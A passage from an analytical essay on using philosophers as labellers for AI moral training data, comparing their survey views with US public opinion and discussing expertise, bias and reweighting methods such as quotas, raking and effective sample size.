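Most bioethicists accept some contested medical practices but not others. In the US survey, 82% thought it permissible to select embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, but only 22% thought the same of selecting for traits like height or eye colour, and only 15% of paying people for organs such as kidneys. The philosophers' question about "human genetic engineering" doesn't distinguish between preventing disease and choosing a child's height, so their 64% might hide a similar split. Labels on a case about a designer baby could be much stricter than that figure suggests.

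### Religion and euthanasia

In the international survey, Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5% of theists and 10% of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible. This gap of about 50 points is close to the earlier estimate of 54 points for philosophers from the PhilPapers correlation.

The gap on voluntary active euthanasia, in which a doctor kills a patient who asks to die, was even larger. Among theists, 75% disagreed that it is permissible, compared with 3.7% of atheists.

 

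Raising the share of theists from philosophers' 22% to the 80% assumed for US adults would change the share of "impermissible" labels by

(0.80 − 0.22) × (0.75 − 0.037) ≈ 0.41,

from about 19% to about 61%. This is a larger shift than the one for abortion, and it overshoots the public, since only 45% of US adults tell Gallup that doctor-assisted suicide is wrong. Some people accept assisted suicide, where the patient takes the final step, but not euthanasia, which may account for part of the difference. The estimate is also rough because the overall results imply that only about 40 of the 200 bioethicists were theists. Still, it adds to the earlier evidence that religious academics may be stricter than ordinary believers.

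### The outlooks gained and lost

Labels from philosophers would overweight a secular outlook that is suspicious of state punishment, permissive about early abortion and strict about what people eat. They would underweight religious and traditional views of life, death and the family, and the retributive view that some criminals deserve to die.

The retributive view is common among US adults. Oliphant and Cerda report that 68% consider the death penalty morally justified for murder, while only 39% think it deters serious crime. So at least 29% consider it justified without thinking that it deters. Some of them may want to make sure that a murderer never kills again, but many presumably think he deserves to die. Since 73% of adults see some risk of executing an innocent person, at least 41% must consider the death penalty justified despite seeing that risk.

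A philosopher who opposes the death penalty could easily write a rubric that rewards answers for discussing deterrence, wrongful convictions and racial disparities, all of which are relevant, but has no criterion about what the murderer deserves. Her training doesn't force this omission, since Kant, whose ethics many deontologists draw on, thought justice required executing murderers. But if three-quarters of the pool rejects the death penalty, few rubric writers will have much reason to present the strongest argument that murderers deserve it.

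The disagreement over animals seems to be mostly about the moral implications of their suffering, and less about whether they suffer. In the Faunalytics summary, 91.7% of participants believed that animals feel pain in roughly the same way as humans. Philosophers were, if anything, more cautious about animal minds, with 65.3% accepting that some fish are conscious. The disagreement may also be partly factual, because 62.2% of the same participants believed that farm animals are treated well, and 80.1% said their own meat and dairy came from humanely treated animals. Someone who learned otherwise might move closer to the philosophers without changing any moral principle.

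The egalitarian part of the outlook is less uniform than one might expect. Cranston (2024), in *At the Table or On the Menu*, takes the US survey of bioethicists to confirm a longstanding complaint that medical ethics is far to the left. The international survey partly fits this, since 83% agreed that the United States should adopt universal healthcare. But the same bioethicists were most divided on three statements about transgender people. On whether trans women should compete in women's sports, 28% agreed, 44% disagreed and the rest couldn't say. On puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria, 35% agreed and 33.5% disagreed. Those who couldn't say may not know the evidence, although some may have preferred not to answer because philosophers are reluctant to defend right-leaning conclusions.

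### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory offers another way to describe what the labels would lack. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed it with several colleagues, and it sorts moral concerns into five "foundations":

- care, or protecting others from harm
- fairness
- loyalty to one's group
- respect for authority
- sanctity, the sense that some things are sacred and some acts degrading even if they hurt nobody.

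In moral foundations questionnaires, people on the left tend to give much more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while people on the right weigh all five more evenly.

If philosophers resemble other left-leaning people in this respect, their labels would underweight loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt's early research included a story about a woman who cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom with. A labeller who looks only for harm or unfairness will find nothing wrong with this, but one who cares about loyalty may find it shameful. Haidt's participants with high social status were less likely than others to condemn such harmless offences, which is another reason to expect philosophers to tolerate them.

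This is an inference, because the PhilPapers Survey doesn't include the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and left-leaning philosophers may differ from left-leaning people in general. Their views on eating meat, for example, are much stricter.

Kurt Gray, another psychologist, disputes the theory. He argues that all moral judgement is about perceived harm, and that people who condemn a "harmless" act usually see a victim, such as the person's soul or the wider community. If he is right, the religious labeller and the secular one both care about harm but disagree about who can be harmed. A developer would then learn more by asking labellers whom an act hurts than by scoring them on sanctity. The standard questionnaire also measures sanctity partly by asking what God would approve of, so religious people score high partly because of how the questions are written.

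The five foundations are also a poor guide to disagreement over capital punishment, because both sides can appeal to fairness. A supporter may think a murderer deserves death because the punishment fits the crime, while an opponent may object that poor defendants get worse lawyers. Later versions of the questionnaire separate proportionality from equality, which fits this disagreement much better than a contrast between people who value fairness and people who don't.

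### Three cases

A prosecutor asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to seek the death penalty for a man who tortured and murdered two hostages. If philosophers answer this as they answered the survey, a majority of five randomly chosen philosophers would label it "permissible" only about 5% of the time. A majority of five randomly chosen US adults, leaving out those with no clear answer, would do so about 85% of the time using Oliphant and Cerda's figures and 63% using Gallup's.

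Politics accounts for some of this. Suppose that 92% of philosophers and half of the public are Democrats, counting only the two main parties. In Pew's survey, Republicans are 30 points more likely than Democrats to call the death penalty morally justified. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that they are 43 points more likely to call it acceptable. Party would then shift the labels by about 13 points of a 50-point total gap using Pew's figures, or 18 points of a 34-point gap using Gallup's, so party alone would explain between about a quarter and a half of the gap.

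Adding education explains more of the gap. Oliphant and Cerda found that 66% of US adults favour the death penalty for murder, but only 36% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree do. The earlier estimate for US philosophers was 26%. Comparing philosophers with highly educated Democrats instead of all adults therefore cuts the gap from 40 points to 10, though the questions are not identical. On this issue, philosophers look much like other people of their class and politics.

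In the second case, a married man asks for help inventing a work trip so he can spend a weekend with his lover. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on the morality of married people having an affair*, 90% of US adults call affairs morally wrong, including 92% of Christians and 84% of atheists. Gallup found similarly low acceptance in both parties. Even if every labeler were an atheist, individual labelers would therefore call the affair "wrong" only six percentage points less often than the public, and majorities of five would do so about 97% of the time.

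The PhilPapers Survey has no question about affairs, so philosophers may be more tolerant of them than other atheists are, just as they are stricter about eating meat. People could also give the same label for different reasons. A secular philosopher may object to the deception, while a Christian objects to breaking a vow made before God. If the man's wife has agreed to an open marriage, only the Christian's objection remains, and the skew might then matter a great deal.

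In the third case, a user asks for a recipe for roast lamb, and labellers must decide whether giving it to her would help her do something wrong. Based on the survey's figures, a majority on a panel of five philosophers would call eating the lamb impermissible about 47% of the time. For a panel of five US adults, the figure would be less than 0.1%.

Unlike the gap on capital punishment, the gap on eating meat doesn't shrink when philosophers are compared with particular parts of the public. The survey by Mangels and colleagues breaks down vegetarianism by age, sex, region, race, income, home ownership, marriage and type of area, and no more than 8% of people in any group avoid meat and fish altogether. These figures describe what people eat, and some meat-eaters surely feel guilty about it. But at most 4% of all adults call meat-eating wrong, so probably no large group comes near the philosophers'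 45%. The philosophers' demographic traits can't explain much of their view, because it is so rare among other people with those traits. Its popularity among philosophers must come mainly from something about philosophy itself, such as its arguments, its fashions or the people it attracts.

### How the target population changes the answer

Most of the figures so far describe all US adults, but a developer may have a different population in mind. For each group, the next table gives the ratio of the share of philosophers who call capital punishment impermissible (75.1%) to the share of the group that opposes the death penalty for murder in Oliphant and Cerda's survey. The survey percentages concern policy, so the ratio for all adults differs slightly from the earlier one.

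| Target population | Oppose the death penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 12% | 6.3 |
| Adults with no education beyond high school | 26% | 2.9 |
| All US adults | 32% | 2.3 |
| Adults with a postgraduate degree | 46% | 1.6 |
| Black adults | 48% | 1.6 |
| Liberal Democrats | 62% | 1.2 |

Labels from philosophers would represent liberal Democrats quite well and conservative Republicans very badly. A company selling a legal assistant to law firms and one selling a general chatbot to the whole country could reasonably disagree about whether these labels are representative enough.

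Views on abortion show a similar pattern. In Gallup's poll, 73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans consider it morally acceptable, so philosophers are 1.1 times as likely as Democrats and 4.5 times as likely as Republicans to hold that view. Acceptance also varies with age, from 68% of adults under 35 to 37% of those aged 55 or over. The philosophers' skew would therefore be a smaller problem for a chatbot used mostly by students than for one used mostly by pensioners.

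Philosophers' views on meat, by contrast, are unrepresentative of practically every large group in the US. Philosophers might not overrepresent opposition to meat in India, where a large minority of people are vegetarian, often for religious reasons. But an Indian labeller who avoids meat because of caste customs or Jain teaching about non-violence would still write a different rubric from an American philosopher who objects to factory farming. The PhilPapers Survey reached very few philosophers who could write the Indian labeller's rubric.

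## Whether the difference is error or expertise

Philosophers are at least eleven times as likely as US adults to think that eating meat is wrong. They may have noticed something that most people overlook, or they may share a prejudice that is rare outside philosophy. Premise 4 of the argument against ethicist labels was that superior knowledge does not fully explain why philosophers' moral views differ from the target population's.

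### Selection and learning

Philosophers' moral views may differ from the public's because philosophers know the arguments better. An ethicist who teaches a course on capital punishment has read the main arguments about desert, deterrence and wrongful convictions, and has heard students attack all of them. Most people have not. If one side has the better arguments, studying them should tend to move people towards that side.

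But the same gap could arise even if studying philosophy changed no one's views. Suppose philosophy appeals mainly to secular, left-leaning teenagers. Philosophers would then agree about abortion because they agreed about it at eighteen, and anyone who surveyed them thirty years later could mistake those early opinions for conclusions they had reached through research.

If learning produces the gap, philosophy students should start out thinking much like other students and diverge from them as they study. If selection produces it, they should differ from the start, or the ones who disagree with their teachers should drop out. The best test would follow a large group of students from before their first philosophy class to the end of their doctorates, and keep questioning those who left philosophy.

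Surveys of people already in the field provide less direct evidence. In the survey by Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues, graduate students leaned left about as often as professors. The political skew is therefore mostly present by graduate school, so learning philosophy could explain it only if undergraduate courses caused most of it.

Selection could also favour expertise if more able people tended to be left-wing. Peters gives two reasons to doubt this in *Implicit Bias, Ideological Bias, and Epistemic Risks in Philosophy*. He cites Duarte and colleagues (2015), who concluded that meta-analyses show no consistent advantage in intelligence for liberals. He also notes that conservatives are well represented in electrical engineering and economics, which presumably demand as much ability as philosophy.

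### Do specialists know better?

If studying a question leads to better answers, the people who have studied it most should differ from their colleagues. Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists with other philosophers on each question in their survey. The table shows some of the significant differences, leaving out "other" answers.

| Specialism | View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
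| Philosophy of religion | Theism | 78% | 17% |
| Decision theory | Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 77% | 54% |
| Gender, race and sexuality | Preserve gender categories | 7% | 26% |
| Social and political philosophy | Egalitarianism | 71% | 54% |
| Applied ethics | Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% |
| Applied ethics | Human genetic engineering is permissible | 83% | 76% |

The gap between specialists and other philosophers is very large in philosophy of religion. Reading the arguments for God's existence may persuade some people, but it seems at least as likely that believers choose the field because they already care about God. Bourget and Chalmers think there may be a case for giving specialists' opinions extra weight where specialising has shaped those opinions. They add that their data do not show whether specialising influences opinions or the reverse, or whether specialists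 are more often right.

This makes it harder to defend philosophers' labels on abortion as expertise. By the earlier estimates, most of the gap between philosophers and US adults on early abortion would disappear if the pool of philosophers had the same share of theists as the public. The defence therefore depends heavily on whether philosophers' atheism is a sign of expertise, yet specialists in philosophy of religion disagree with the rest of the profession about theism. A defender who trusts specialists because they know the arguments should take theism more seriously. The defender could reply that believers gravitate to philosophy of religion, but this accepts that selection can produce a gap of 61 points. The defender would then need a reason to think that selection did not also produce the atheism of the wider profession.

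Religion is an obvious motive for choosing philosophy of religion but a much less obvious one for choosing or avoiding philosophy as a whole, so selection by religious belief may be weaker in the profession at large. It could still be substantial, however, and the survey does not measure it.

Newcomb's problem provides better evidence of learning. A person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would leave the open one. Few people choose decision theory, the study of rational choice, because of a childhood conviction about this puzzle. The 23-point gap between specialists and others is therefore probably due more to study than the gap over God is, although students who like the argument for taking both boxes may also be more likely to stay in the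 field.

Students are much more likely to start philosophy with opinions about abortion, gender and the death penalty than about Newcomb's problem, so on these subjects a difference between specialists and their colleagues is weak evidence of learning. The survey shows no significant specialist effect for abortion or capital punishment. If the relevant specialists are the applied ethicists, the survey could have missed a difference of up to about six or seven points, but not a large one. Perhaps every philosopher already knows the main arguments on these issues, or perhaps the arguments don't change people's views much.

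### Changes from 2009 to 2020

As a group, philosophers who answered both PhilPapers surveys mostly shifted by less than two points. This is consistent with philosophers forming their views early and keeping them, but does not prove it, because individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Even if hardly anyone changed their mind after becoming a professor, they could have learned their views as students.

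The largest swing in this group was on the trolley problem. The share who would switch the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and the share who would not rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. The questionnaire may have caused this change, rather than moral learning. The 2009 survey did not include the footbridge case, and in 2020 some respondents saw that case before the trolley problem. Among respondents who took a side, 77.5% of those who saw the footbridge case first would switch, compared with 89.2% of those who did not.

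(One table in the paper gives these two figures the other way round. This looks like a labelling slip, because both the text and a more detailed table indicate that seeing the footbridge case first makes people less willing to switch.)

If half of the respondents saw the footbridge case first, the order alone would lower the share who would switch by about six points. Among people who took both surveys, the share also fell by six points, from about 92% to 86%, excluding "other" answers. The survey's biggest apparent change of mind may therefore result mostly from adding one question.

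This group's answers on moral theory also changed. The share choosing consequentialism alone fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, while the share choosing virtue ethics alone rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories at once, which may explain some of the fall in consequentialism but not the rise in virtue ethics. At least a few philosophers seem to have changed their theory in mid-career. Apart from the trolley problem, the 2009 survey had no practical moral questions, so it provides no evidence about whether philosophers change their minds on abortion or the death penalty.

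### Tests of expert judgement

Another approach is to test how good philosophers' judgements are, whatever their source. This research began with a dispute about philosophical method. Experimenters found that irrelevant factors affect ordinary people's intuitions about hypothetical cases, and some concluded that philosophers should stop relying on such intuitions. The most popular reply is that philosophers are trained experts and may not share laypeople's weaknesses. Horvath and Wiegmann call this the "expertise defense" in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

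Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. Opinion surveys show that they differ on several moral issues, but can't show that the philosophers' views are better, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to compare them with. Researchers therefore test whether judgements change with something that should not matter morally, such as the order in which a person reads two cases.

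In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases. Some pairs contrasted killing as a means with killing as a side effect, some contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, and some contrasted identical conduct with different results, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely. The order of the cases affected all the groups to a similar degree.

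The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which implies that it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. A shift in a principle could matter more for AI labels than a shift in a verdict, because a rubric writer may turn the principle into a criterion.

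*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study, designed to make any effect of expertise easier to detect. It tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across both groups, the average rating for switching the trolley was 3.2 (slightly good) when that case came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone into the trolley's path.

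Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other participants. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these cases or already had stable opinions about them. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long but were just as susceptible to order effects. Ethicists seemed somewhat more susceptible than other philosophers, though this could be chance.

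The wording of a choice had a still larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

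Responding to some of these differences may be rational. A reader could take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because the wording had much less influence on responses to the second scenario participants read, and people familiar with the puzzle should know that the numbers are exact.

Their results for principles were less consistent. In 2015, the order of the trolley cases made no significant difference to philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%), so the 16-point shift in the earlier study may not be reliable. They also say their main finding surprised them, and they still suspect that some higher level of expertise would protect people from order effects.

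Horvath and Wiegmann broadened the tests to five kinds of irrelevant framing. In one case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can lure it away by making a noise, but a fisherman is in its new path. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. Across the five cases combined, framing affected both laypeople and moral philosophers. The effect looked smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

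The shark case is the best result for the expertise defence, since the wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. This is weak evidence on its own, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups barely differ. Horvath and Wiegmann say philosophers do have a real advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell in advance which ones. A developer would therefore have to test philosophers on each type of case.

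Philosophers do better on some measures of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers outperformed others on arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Selection could explain these results as easily as training could. In another study they cite, a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve students' performance on a standard reasoning task.

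### From order effects to political bias

Order effects weaken the claim that philosophical training removes irrelevant influences on moral judgement. If ethicists cannot discount the order in which they see two familiar cases, even when told to reflect carefully, there is little reason to presume that they can discount their own religion or politics.

However, order effects do not show that religion or politics distorts philosophers' judgements. They can't explain the gap between philosophers and the public either, because an influence that affects both groups equally would not create a difference between them. A developer can deal with order effects by showing the cases in a random order, so that the influence roughly cancels out over many labellers. Randomising the order would not remove any influence of religion, because most of the labellers would still be secular.

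Order effects also seem rare. Bourget and Chalmers checked 9,900 comparisons between questions in the 2020 survey and found two significant effects, of which the trolley effect was by far the clearer, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about one. Answers about God showed no significant order effect when paired with a question about whether a designer explains the laws of physics. Philosophers' opinions on established controversies are therefore probably quite stable, but prejudices are typically as stable as knowledge.

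A better test for political bias would vary only the politics of a case. Labellers could, for example, grade two arguments with the same structure and the same flaw, one for raising the minimum wage and one for abolishing it. Peters cites a similar study from 1975, in which left-leaning psychologists considered a paper more publishable when its results agreed with their politics. The study is old and not about philosophers, but it does measure this kind of bias.

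### The argument from uniformity

Philosophers could also go wrong collectively without being unusually biased as individuals. People tend to look harder for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, which psychologists call confirmation bias. This can be useful in a politically mixed field, where each side finds the other's mistakes, but in a uniform field everyone overlooks the same ones. Discussion may then make matters worse through group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to reach more extreme views after talking to each other.

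Peters applies this reasoning to philosophy, drawing on Duarte and colleagues' argument about psychology. He argues that if conservatives are scarce in philosophy and philosophers are biased against them, the field will probably form less reliable beliefs, especially on topics where people with different politics reach different conclusions. He compares this with the familiar argument that philosophers know less than they could if gender or racial bias keeps good philosophers out of the field. Peters describes himself as very much left of centre, so his argument is not just a complaint on behalf of his own political side.

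The argument is stronger for ethics than for psychology because experiments can expose a mistake that psychologists share but cannot show whether a murderer deserves to die.

One reply is that agreement may be a sign of truth. Astronomers agree that the Earth goes round the Sun, and the lack of dissenters is not a flaw in astronomy. But how strongly agreement supports a conclusion depends on how people came to agree. Suppose ten philosophers all say a practice is wrong, and each had a 60% chance of being right. If they judged independently, their agreement is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. Someone who started out undecided should then be about 98% confident that they are right.

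Now suppose that all ten took their view from the same kind of upbringing, which had a 60% chance of leading them to the right answer. Their agreement is only 1.5 times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong, so the undecided person should be 60% confident, as if she had asked one philosopher. Real philosophers fall somewhere between these extremes. They don't just repeat what they heard as children, but a survey in which 86% of them agree is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

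A second reply is that ideological balance is not evidence of truth. The political centre differs between Sweden and Texas, and a panel that matched US opinion in 1850 would have included many defenders of slavery. Peters himself concedes that excluding some positions, such as those of the extreme right, may benefit philosophy, and that the benefits of a bias against conservatives could outweigh its harms.

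This reply shows that philosophers' conclusions can count for something even if philosophers don't resemble the electorate, but it doesn't address the worry about missing critics. A few able dissenters can expose a field's weak arguments if others take them seriously. Philosophers are also used to defending positions they don't hold, which makes up for some of the missing dissent. But they are less willing to do this for right-leaning conclusions, which are the ones that most need defenders.

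### Premise 4 issue by issue

Premise 4 is more plausible for some issues than for others. On early abortion, most of the gap between philosophers and US adults is associated with differences in religion, and specialists seem to hold much the same views as other philosophers. Knowledge of the arguments therefore explains the gap poorly. The philosophers may still be right, but a developer would need some reason to think so besides the fact that they are philosophers.

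On capital punishment, philosophers are only about ten points away from Democrats with postgraduate degrees. If philosophers' opposition came from expertise in ethics, we would expect them to differ more from educated people who have never studied the subject. Education in general might improve judgement about the death penalty, but then a developer could get similar labels from left-leaning lawyers or chemists.

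Philosophers' disapproval of eating meat is the best candidate for a view that reflects expertise, because their demographic traits explain so little of it. Applied ethicists disapprove more than other philosophers do, as we would expect if the disapproval came from learning. The argument from uniformity also has little force here, because about half of the profession thinks eating meat is permissible and has good reason to look for flaws in the case against it.

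But if half of the experts accept a practice such as eating meat and nearly half condemn it, a developer can't treat either verdict as the expert answer. At most, philosophers' knowledge supports the view that the question is much harder than the public thinks. That would justify having a model take the arguments against eating meat seriously, but not marking every meat recipe as wrong.

### If there are no moral truths

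The debate about expertise assumes that moral questions have correct answers. If they don't, philosophers' labels can have representational bias but not accuracy bias. Sixty-two percent of philosophers support moral realism, but using that majority to show that moral expertise is possible would already assume that philosophers have it.

Bourget and Chalmers also asked a more detailed question about what morality is, and about 5% of respondents favoured error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to describe facts that do not exist. An error theorist thinks the label "wrong" is as false of murder as it is of eating lamb. If error theory is correct, no pool of labellers could be more accurate than another in its moral verdicts, and a developer could only ask whose opinions the labels represent.

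Another 11% favoured expressivism, the view that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. Expressivists can still criticise attitudes that are inconsistent or depend on false information. Someone who hates cruelty to animals might eat chicken because she wrongly believes that the farm treats its birds well, and an ethicist who knows more about farming could correct her by her own standards. A reply in the comments on Horvath and Wiegmann's article, apparently from one of them, makes a similar point about framing, that even if intuitions reveal only our existing commitments, a misleading description can prevent us from seeing them.

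Constructivism, which 21% favoured, is roughly the view that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as full information and fair discussion. Philosophers might be unusually good at working out what people would accept under those conditions. But the answer could depend on whose values enter the discussion, so if only secular liberals take part, their conclusions may be inaccurate because the group is unrepresentative.

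A simple form of cultural relativism removes the distinction between the two kinds of bias. On this view, an act is wrong in a society if most of its members disapprove of it. In the earlier example, most of a country's adults accept caning children for spelling mistakes. If this view is true, caning is permissible there, and the nine philosophers who condemn it are mistaken only because they are in the minority.

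## Reweighting a pool of philosophers

A developer who decides that philosophers' labels are too secular can address this without replacing the philosophers. She can recruit more theists among them, give more weight to the theists she already has, or keep labels from different outlooks separate. She can also publish the labellers' traits with the data so that others can make their own corrections.

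### Recruiting by quota

A quota fixes in advance how many labellers must have a given trait. To match the assumed 80% share of theists among US adults, a developer who wants 100 philosophers would reserve 80 places for theists. About 22% of philosophers who take a side on God are theists, so she would have to screen about 360 such philosophers to fill those places. This is feasible, though she should not recruit only from philosophy of religion, whose specialists lean further right than other philosophers and are mostly Christian.

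Applying the same quota to a pool she has already hired is wasteful. If 22 of her 100 philosophers are theists, the largest panel that is 80% theist has about 27 members, and she would have to discard the labels of the other 73. For this reason, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, recommends choosing the pool carefully at the start and recording annotators' traits so that developers can correct the balance later.

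### Reweighting step by step

Reweighting keeps everyone's labels but counts some more than others. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt the method from survey research. The developer first finds out which traits affect the labels. She then asks the labellers about those traits, looks up how common each trait is in the target population, and calculates a weight for each group:

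weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

For the philosophers, a theist's weight is 0.80 / 0.22, or about 3.6, and everyone else's is 0.20 / 0.78, or about 0.26. In a pool of 100, the 22 theists then have a total weight of 80 and the other 78 have a total weight of 20.

Finally, the developer uses the weights in training. Eckman and colleagues do this by copying labels. If one group has half the weight it should relative to another, they include each of its labels twice. With the philosophers, each theist's label would have to appear about 14 times as often as anyone else's.

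### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the results less precise, because they depend heavily on a few people. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If everyone has the same weight, the effective sample size is the actual number of labellers. For the reweighted philosophers, it is

100² / (22 × 3.64² + 78 × 0.256²) ≈ 34.

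So 100 reweighted labellers provide about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones. If half of the labellers hold some view, the margin of error grows from about 10 to 17 percentage points. The weights and the figure of 34 are calculations from the survey's percentages, not published results.

*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to survey software, gives Kish's formula in another form, as one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. The coefficient of variation is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Here the formula gives 2.96, and 100 divided by 2.96 is again 34.

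A developer can limit the loss by correcting only part of the skew:

| Theists count as | Weight of a theist | Weight of anyone else | Effective size of a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (no correction) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 0.77 | 84 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 0.51 | 54 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 0.26 | 34 |

Full correction is worthwhile only if theists and others differ enough on the question. With 100 labellers per case and an evenly divided pool, the gap must exceed about 12 points for the reduction in bias to outweigh the loss of precision. The estimated gap on early abortion is more than four times that. Where theists and atheists hardly differ, the developer should leave the weights equal.

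Weights also work badly with small panels. If five random philosophers label each case, 29% of the panels will contain no theist, and weighting cannot correct them. Another 41% will contain exactly one, who will decide the verdict alone because her weight of 3.6 exceeds the other four labellers' combined weight of about 1. Keeping the individual labels and applying the weights across the whole dataset is therefore better than holding a weighted vote on each case.

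### Matching several traits at once

Matching religion alone may leave the pool too left-wing, too male and too Anglophone. One solution is to calculate a separate weight for each combination of the four traits, or cell. Two categories each for religion, gender and country (English-speaking or not) and three for politics make 24 cells. If the four traits are independent and philosophers have the shares found in the surveys described earlier, a random pool of 100 would leave seven or eight of these cells empty.

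Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell, because nobody in it has labels that could count for more, and it does little better with a nearly empty one. On the same assumptions, the pool would contain about one theist woman from outside the English-speaking countries. If the target population is the world's adults and such women make up a quarter of them, which is probably an underestimate, her labels would make up a quarter of the weighted result.

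Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, show how quickly this problem grows. Their index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sample has the same mix of people as the population. They applied it to a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 respondents per round across dozens of countries. The survey scored 0.99 on average for gender alone, but only 0.34 for country, gender and age together. That combination has 2,699 cells, and even the best choice of 1,000 people would score only 0.79.

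One way around the problem is raking, which matches the population total for each trait but not for every combination of traits. The developer adjusts the weights to match the population on religion, then politics, then gender, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) explains that this avoids empty cells because it doesn't need the full cross-classification. But a raked pool can have the right shares of women and theists even if nearly all its theists are men. If theist women have distinctive views on abortion or contraception, the labels will still underrepresent those views.

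### The PhilPapers correction

Bourget and Chalmers reweighted respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey so that the mix of genders and specialisms matched that of the philosophers they had invited. Only two results changed by more than five percentage points, though support for socialism rose from 50.7% to 54.3%. The largest change, of nearly ten points, was on whether true contradictions are impossible, a question that should matter little for moral labels.

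Bourget and Chalmers could not add region as a third trait, partly because their 1,785 respondents were too few to divide three ways. A developer with 50 or 100 philosophers is therefore very unlikely to be able to match four traits.

This correction adjusted the sample to match the profession, and it did not make philosophers more like the public. If most US adults prefer capitalism, the change in support for socialism moved the results further from the public's view. Correcting one skew can widen the overall gap with the public, as the earlier example of capital punishment showed.

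Weighting also doesn't correct for unrecorded traits. Bourget and Chalmers think their respondents were probably unrepresentative in ways they could not measure. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias, because those traits explained little of how people voted. Weighting philosophers by gender and age, the traits that developers most often record, could easily have as little effect on abortion labels. And because philosophers' demographic traits explain so little of their disapproval of eating meat, weighting by those traits is unlikely to bring their disapproval close to the public's.

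### Tests of weights and quotas

Recent tests of these methods use lay annotators, so they show whether the methods work in principle but not how well they would work with philosophers. Eckman and colleagues ran a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of annotator, one more inclined to call a tweet offensive. They trained models on labels from a balanced pool, from pools with too few of the more easily offended type, and from an unbalanced pool corrected by copying labels.

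Models trained on the unbalanced pools predicted less accurately what share of annotators would call a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types moved further apart. Copying the missing type's labels reduced the error to about that of the balanced pool. The models' yes-or-no verdicts were about equally accurate whichever pool they learned from, so a developer who checks only the verdicts could miss both the bias and the benefit of correcting it.

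For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, correction brought no clear improvement across all the tweets, though it seemed to help on those that divided the annotators. Contested moral cases are more like those tweets than the full set. However, the simulation favoured reweighting, because the researchers weighted by exactly the trait that caused the disagreement. In practice, as they acknowledge, it is hard to know which traits affect the labels.

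*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares weights with quotas. Sana, Wu and Wells used an existing set of preferences from 1,394 people and tried to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met all the quotas had only 145 members. They trained one model on this panel's preferences, one on all 1,394 people's preferences with weights, and one on the same full set without weights.

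GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 rules for chatbots, which came from a representative group of about 1,000 US adults. The panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, while the reweighted model beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The study gives only weak evidence that quotas work much better than weights. Sana and colleagues prove that their weights have the same effect as averaging over all the panels the quota lottery could have drawn, so better average representation can't explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. The panel they drew may have been a lucky one, or training repeatedly on a tenth of the data may have helped for some other reason, though the panel's model still came first after shorter training. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the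 US. All 145 came from the existing pool, so the study did not test recruiting new people by quota.

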